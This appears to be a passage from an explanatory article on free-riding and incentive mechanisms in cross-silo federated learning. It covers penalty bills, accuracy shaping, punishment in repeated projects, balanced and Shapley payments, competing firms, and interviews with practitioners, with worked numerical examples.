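Under the last three rules, an organisation does better by contributing if the other nine contribute. But a worse model is a weak penalty when few others contribute, because even the full model is then worth little. If non-contributors get no model, an organisation gains by contributing only when at least three others do. If they get a half-value model, at least five others must contribute. The bill makes contributing the better choice whatever the others do, provided that the organisation can't avoid it by leaving the group. A group may therefore need a few committed contributors, or a contract signed in advance, to get started.

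All three remedies also require the server to know who contributed. Suppose it bills a non-contributor with probability $d$ and wrongly bills a contributor with probability $e$. A bill of size $b$ then makes contributing worthwhile only if

$$(d-e)\,b > 2$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, the bill has to exceed 2.5. With $d = 0.6$ and $e = 0.4$, it has to exceed 10, and an honest contributor can expect to lose more than 4 of its 7 to mistaken bills. If the server is no better than chance at telling free-riders from contributors, no bill is large enough.

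Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* that when payments or access depend on a score, participants have a reason to raise the score instead of improving the model. They add that privacy protection makes this harder to notice. They suggest combining public and private tests and using a limited audit budget to check the participants with the greatest opportunity to manipulate their scores.

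### Tying accuracy to data

The game allows only two choices, but real participants can also decide how much data to collect. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, analysed this decision for participants that want an accurate model and pay a fixed cost for each example. They proved that under the equal-model rule, only the participant with the lowest cost collects anything, and it collects no more than it would have alone.

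Their simplified accuracy formula shows why. Suppose $m$ examples give an accuracy of $0.95 - 2/\sqrt{m}$, and each example costs the equivalent of 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A participant working alone stops at 100 examples, because the next one would add less than 0.1 points. Its model is 75% accurate, and its net benefit after data costs is 0.65. Another participant with eight times the cost per example would stop at 25 when working alone. If it can use the first participant's 100 examples for free, it has no reason to collect any.

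Karimireddy and colleagues propose a rule they call accuracy shaping. A participant that supplies no more data than it would have collected alone gets a model only as good as one trained on its own data. Beyond that amount, each example it supplies raises its model's accuracy by slightly more than enough to offset the cost of the example, until the participant has the best model that everyone's data can produce.

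For ten participants with the costs above, the formulas give the following results. The last row shows the contributions that would make the participants best off as a group.

| Arrangement | Examples in total | Accuracy | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone trains alone | 100 each, not shared | 75% | 0.65 |
| Equal-model rule | 100 | 75% | 0.74 |
| Accuracy shaping | 2,609 | 91% | 0.65 |
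| Best for the participants | 464 | 86% | 0.81 |

Under accuracy shaping, participants collect 26 times as much data as under the equal-model rule, but they are no better off than if they had trained alone. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the whole gain from working together goes into the model's accuracy, and so to the people who use it. That may suit a regulator who wants safer self-driving cars, their main example. A group of hospitals paying for its own data would be better off collecting less than a fifth as much data.

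If participants respond as predicted, the threat of a weaker model leads each one to supply enough data to earn the full model, so they all receive it. Shapley-based model rewards, by contrast, permanently leave a smaller contributor with a weaker model.

This result depends on participants being able to collect as much data as they want at a constant cost. A small hospital can't do this because it has a limited number of patients. If it had only 150 examples in this case, it would receive a model with 80% accuracy, while the others' models reached about 91%. The theory also assumes that all examples are equally useful, that the server can verify what they cost, and that nobody submits fake data. Karimireddy and colleagues extend the rule to unknown costs, but note that the server would need some way to verify the costs when data stay private.

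### Punishment in repeated projects

Hospitals and banks that retrain a model every week or month can make future cooperation depend on past behaviour. *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Chen, 2021) models this as a repeated game with no final round. In each project, an organisation chooses how many of its examples to train on, weighing the cost of computing against the accuracy lost from using fewer.

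In a single project, the organisations that value accuracy most relative to their computing costs use all their data. At most one other organisation uses part of its data, and the rest free-ride by doing no training. They do this openly, since the model assumes that the server knows how much data everyone used.

Over many projects, the organisations can agree to contribute more and to return permanently to their single-project behaviour if anyone breaks the agreement. Whether this deters an organisation depends on its discount factor $\delta$, the weight it gives to the next project relative to the current one. In the game with ten organisations, breaking the agreement brings 9 instead of 7 once, and zero from then on. Keeping it is the better choice if

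$$\delta \ge \frac{9-7}{9-0} \approx 0.22$$

An organisation therefore needs little patience if the others notice at once. If they take $L$ projects to notice, the condition becomes $\delta^L \ge 0.22$. With $\delta = 0.8$, the value Zhang and colleagues used in their simulations, the threat still works after a delay of six projects but not seven.

The simulations gave each organisation 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Free-riding fell most in a group of 200 organisations, where the number of free-riders dropped by 99.3%, from 137 to one. The amount of data used rose most in a group of 181, where it increased by 82.3%, from 610,000 images to 1,112,299. The 99.3% figure overstates the change in behaviour, because a former free-rider counts as a contributor even if it uses only part of its data. If nearly all 120 free-riders in the group of 181 began contributing, they would have used only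 around 4,200 of their 10,000 images each, on average.

These are calculations of what self-interested organisations would do, and both groups are larger than most cross-silo projects. Zhang and colleagues also assume that organisations have similar data and report their results truthfully, and that the server can verify contributions, for example with trusted hardware.

Permanent punishment is risky if the server makes mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of wrongly accusing each of ten honest organisations in each project, cooperation would collapse after about ten projects on average, without anyone having cheated. The threat may also be hard to believe, since everyone would gain by forgiving the offender and starting again.

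### Payments between participants

Money can change the incentives without weakening anyone's model. In *Incentives in Federated Learning* (2023), Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues designed payments that add up to zero, so the group needs no outside funding. Participant $i$ receives

$$p_i = \beta\,(k_i - \bar{k}_{-i})$$

where $k_i$ is what it spends on its contribution and $\bar{k}_{-i}$ is the average of what the others spend. Those that spend more than this average receive money, and those that spend less pay. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the payments.

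With $\beta = 0.8$ in the game with ten organisations, a lone non-contributor pays 2.4, and the nine contributors receive about 0.27 each. The non-contributor is left with 6.6 instead of the 7 it would have had by contributing. If everyone contributes, no money changes hands. The rule also makes it worthwhile to contribute when no one else does, because a lone contributor receives 2.4 from the others and gains 0.4 overall, while each of the others still gains about 0.73.

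However, a participant that invents an update and convinces the server it cost 3 pays nothing and keeps the full 9. The payments reward apparent spending, so how well they work depends on how accurate the server's information about contributions and costs is.

A later version, *You Get What You Give* (Murhekar, Song and colleagues, 2025), uses payments to give each participant a total benefit equal to its Shapley value. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) proves that such payments generally lead participants to contribute too much. Suppose three hospitals can each contribute at a cost of 2. The first contribution adds 6 to the group's total benefit, the second adds 3 and the third adds 1. The group does best with two contributions, for a net benefit of 5, compared with 4 from three contributions. But three contributors would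 split the total benefit of 10 equally. The third hospital would therefore contribute, because it would get 3.33 at a cost of 2, even though it adds only 1 to the total.

This happens because the Shapley value averages over small groups, in which extra data are worth more than in the full group. Alkarmi and colleagues also show that when participants' data differ, these payments can leave one of them worse off than if it had trained alone, even though its data help the others. They compare these payments with an older economic scheme that reimburses each participant's costs and charges it for the benefits it receives. Under their assumptions, this scheme maximises the group's total benefit and leaves nobody worse off than training alone, as long as no participant's data harm another's model. However, it doesn't match what each participant gets to what it contributes.

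#### Losses along the way

Most of these results describe the outcome after participants have adjusted their contributions, but some participants may leave before then. Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault (2026), in *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, simulated the balanced payments of Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues. At round 200, between 79% and 100% of participants were cumulatively worse off than if they had trained alone.

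That comparison puts the shared model at a disadvantage because, from the first round, it compares an unfinished shared model with a fully trained local one. A hospital that uses only the finished shared model would care less about these early losses, but it would still have to pay for its training.

When Meghrazi and colleagues reduced participants' contributions to keep their losses within a small limit, training collapsed in 56 of 57 runs. The shared model starts untrained, so every participant began with a loss and cut back, and the model never improved. Training worked better when they announced a grace period in advance and let each participant adapt the model's last layer to its own data. On the ten-category photographs, when participants' data differed greatly, participants did at least as well as alone in 88% of cases after the grace period, compared with 14% without these changes.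 On handwritten digits the figure was only 43%, partly because some participants already had perfect accuracy alone.

### Participants with different data

When participants' data differ, it matters who contributes as well as how much. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) analyses participants who each want a certain accuracy on their own data at the lowest cost. In one example, almost all the cases Alice sees are of one kind and almost all of Bob's are of another, but each needs a model that handles both.

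Suppose 2% of Alice's cases are of Bob's kind, and 2% of Bob's are of Alice's. If they contribute one case each, there is a 96% chance that the model is trained on both kinds. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs 149 cases to have a 95% chance of including one of Bob's kind. This wasteful arrangement is stable, because Bob already contributes nothing and Alice can't reach her target with fewer cases. Contributing one case each is also stable, so they could avoid the waste by agreeing to do that. Procaccia and colleagues proved that in other situations even the most efficient stable arrangement requires far more data than full cooperation, by a factor that can grow without limit as accuracy targets tighten. Sometimes no fixed set of contributions is stable.

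Procaccia and colleagues propose a planner that asks participants to describe their data, calculates a nearly minimal set of contributions and reimburses everyone's costs. Because their costs are covered, participants have no reason to misdescribe their data to shift work onto others. The planner has to fund these reimbursements, but it can recover some of the money through fixed fees that don't depend on what a participant reports. For two participants, and under further conditions, the researchers proved that this is the only payment rule of its type that makes honest reporting each participant's best strategy. The planner must know the costs and be able to make participants contribute what it assigns them.

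Participants who did train their updates may also be tempted to distort them when their data differ. Suppose two hospitals have equal weight, and the best value of one parameter is 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Honest reports produce an average of 0.5. If the second hospital reports 1.4, the average becomes 0.8, and the first has a reason to exaggerate in the other direction. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) shows that such incentives can arise without any intent to harm, and proposes balanced payments that make roughly truthful reports the best choice. Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues (2023) found that rational participants may manipulate their updates so strongly that the model learns nothing, and also designed incentives for honesty.

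### When participants compete

Competition makes contributing less worthwhile because each contribution also helps rivals. Suppose that each of the ten organisations loses 0.05 for every unit of value that a rival gets from the model. If all ten contribute, each still gains 7 from the model but loses 4.5 because its nine rivals also benefit, which leaves 2.5. If the loss per unit is 0.08, the total loss is 7.2, which exceeds the gain of 7, so working together makes every organisation worse off. In that case, penalties can force organisations to contribute but cannot make the project worth joining.

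Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market*, analysed two firms that use a shared model to improve competing products. They found that once the firms agree to train together, each contributes all its data, because the improvement in its own product outweighs the help to its rival. This result is less surprising given the assumption that contributing costs nothing. Competition does affect whether the firms agree to train together at all.

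The firm with less data always wants to join. The firm with more data joins only if

$$\frac{f(D_1+D_2)-f(D_2)}{f(D_1+D_2)-f(D_1)} < \frac{2-\gamma^2}{\gamma}$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the larger and smaller firm's amounts of data and $f$ gives the improvement in quality from a given amount. The left side is the smaller firm's gain from pooling divided by the larger firm's. The number $\gamma$ measures how easily customers can replace one product with the other, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for perfect substitutes.

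In one of the settings that Meng and colleagues tested, quality rises with the square root of the amount of data, and the smaller firm has 10 units. Their formulas give these limits:

| Larger firm's data | Its gain in quality | Smaller firm's gain | Larger firm joins if $\gamma$ is below | With a subsidy, if $\gamma$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.85 | 3.16 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 4.58 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
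| 100 | 0.49 | 7.33 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

The last column assumes that the smaller firm pays the larger one to take part. This works at intermediate levels of competition. If the products are too similar, the larger firm loses more than the smaller one gains, so no payment can satisfy both.

Meng and colleagues call the smaller firm a free-rider, but it contributes everything it has, like B in the three-party example. A firm with no data, like C, would give the larger firm no improvement, so the larger firm would refuse to join at any level of competition above zero.

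Other proposals change who works with whom or who gets the revenue. *Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sorts participants into groups in which nobody contributes to a competitor or to a competitor's supporters. *Promoting Collaboration in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that competitors share revenue, which gives each a stake in the others' success.

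### What organisations do in practice

Real projects mostly rely on contracts and choosing partners of similar size. Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people between May and September 2025. Ten worked for platforms that provide federated learning software or services, seven were researchers, and only four came from organisations that own data, in healthcare and finance. Eleven were involved with systems in production and ten with proofs of concept. The study is therefore better evidence about how people set up these projects than about how data owners weigh what they gain and lose.

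The interviewees' worries partly match the theory. Companies whose data give them a competitive advantage feared that the business risks of sharing might outweigh the benefit of a better model, and participants wanted the benefits to be equal or fair. Interviewees expected fewer conflicts in some cases, such as when two small competitors join forces against a larger one or when organisations from different industries combine different kinds of data.

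Their solutions look much less like the theory. Clients and platforms did not actively consider algorithms for estimating contributions or setting rewards. Kuo and colleagues heard of one real project that estimated contributions, but academic researchers did this on a system separate from the participants' network. One platform employee thought data should be valued case by case, starting with the benefit to all members and only then asking whether such fine balancing is needed.

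A single trusted coordinator runs each project, and in larger groups an inner circle of experienced organisations may make the main decisions. The penalties in the contracts are like the bill in the game, except that a court enforces them instead of an algorithm. A contract does not stop anyone from sending invented updates, as Kuo and colleagues point out, but it gives the others a legal way to respond if they find out.

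Choosing similar partners makes equal rewards easier to accept, but it also keeps out the small hospitals that would gain most from a shared model. Kuo and colleagues say this restricts the diversity of networks. Better ways of measuring and rewarding unequal contributions could help if organisations trusted them.

Interviewees also described several obstacles besides free-riding. Some potential clients had never heard of federated learning, kept their data in spreadsheets or could not get several legal departments to agree. One researcher blamed a project's failure on the company's lack of interest in turning it into a product. A payment rule does little for an organisation that has not yet found a reason to take part. Kuo and colleagues compared the interviews with the 200 most cited papers on cross-silo federated learning. They found that the papers focus on technical problems such as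 communication and differences in data, while practitioners talk more about awareness and the need for platforms.

### Evidence about real free-riders

Kuo and colleagues report no case of a participant caught sending invented updates. This is only weak evidence that free-riding is rare. They asked interviewees about their roles, their projects and the barriers to using federated learning, and an interviewee might not volunteer an embarrassing incident. A free-rider might also go unnoticed in a network that never checks updates.

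The sample is also small. Suppose that one production network in ten has a free-rider and that half of these networks notice it. If the eleven interviewees with production systems all came from different networks, there would still be a 57% chance that none of them knew of a case.

The theoretical studies do not fill this gap, because none observed organisations making choices. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best response to a threat of punishment, and Meghrazi and colleagues simulated 30 participants programmed to adjust their contributions in whatever direction increased their reward. A real hospital may also care about its reputation, its patients or its relationship with a partner, and may not know what a percentage point of accuracy is worth to it.

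Honest behaviour under a contract would not show that the penalties caused it, because organisations that accept penalties for contributing too little may be those that intended to contribute anyway. To find out whether penalties change behaviour, researchers would have to compare similar groups with and without them, and check independently which participants had done the training.
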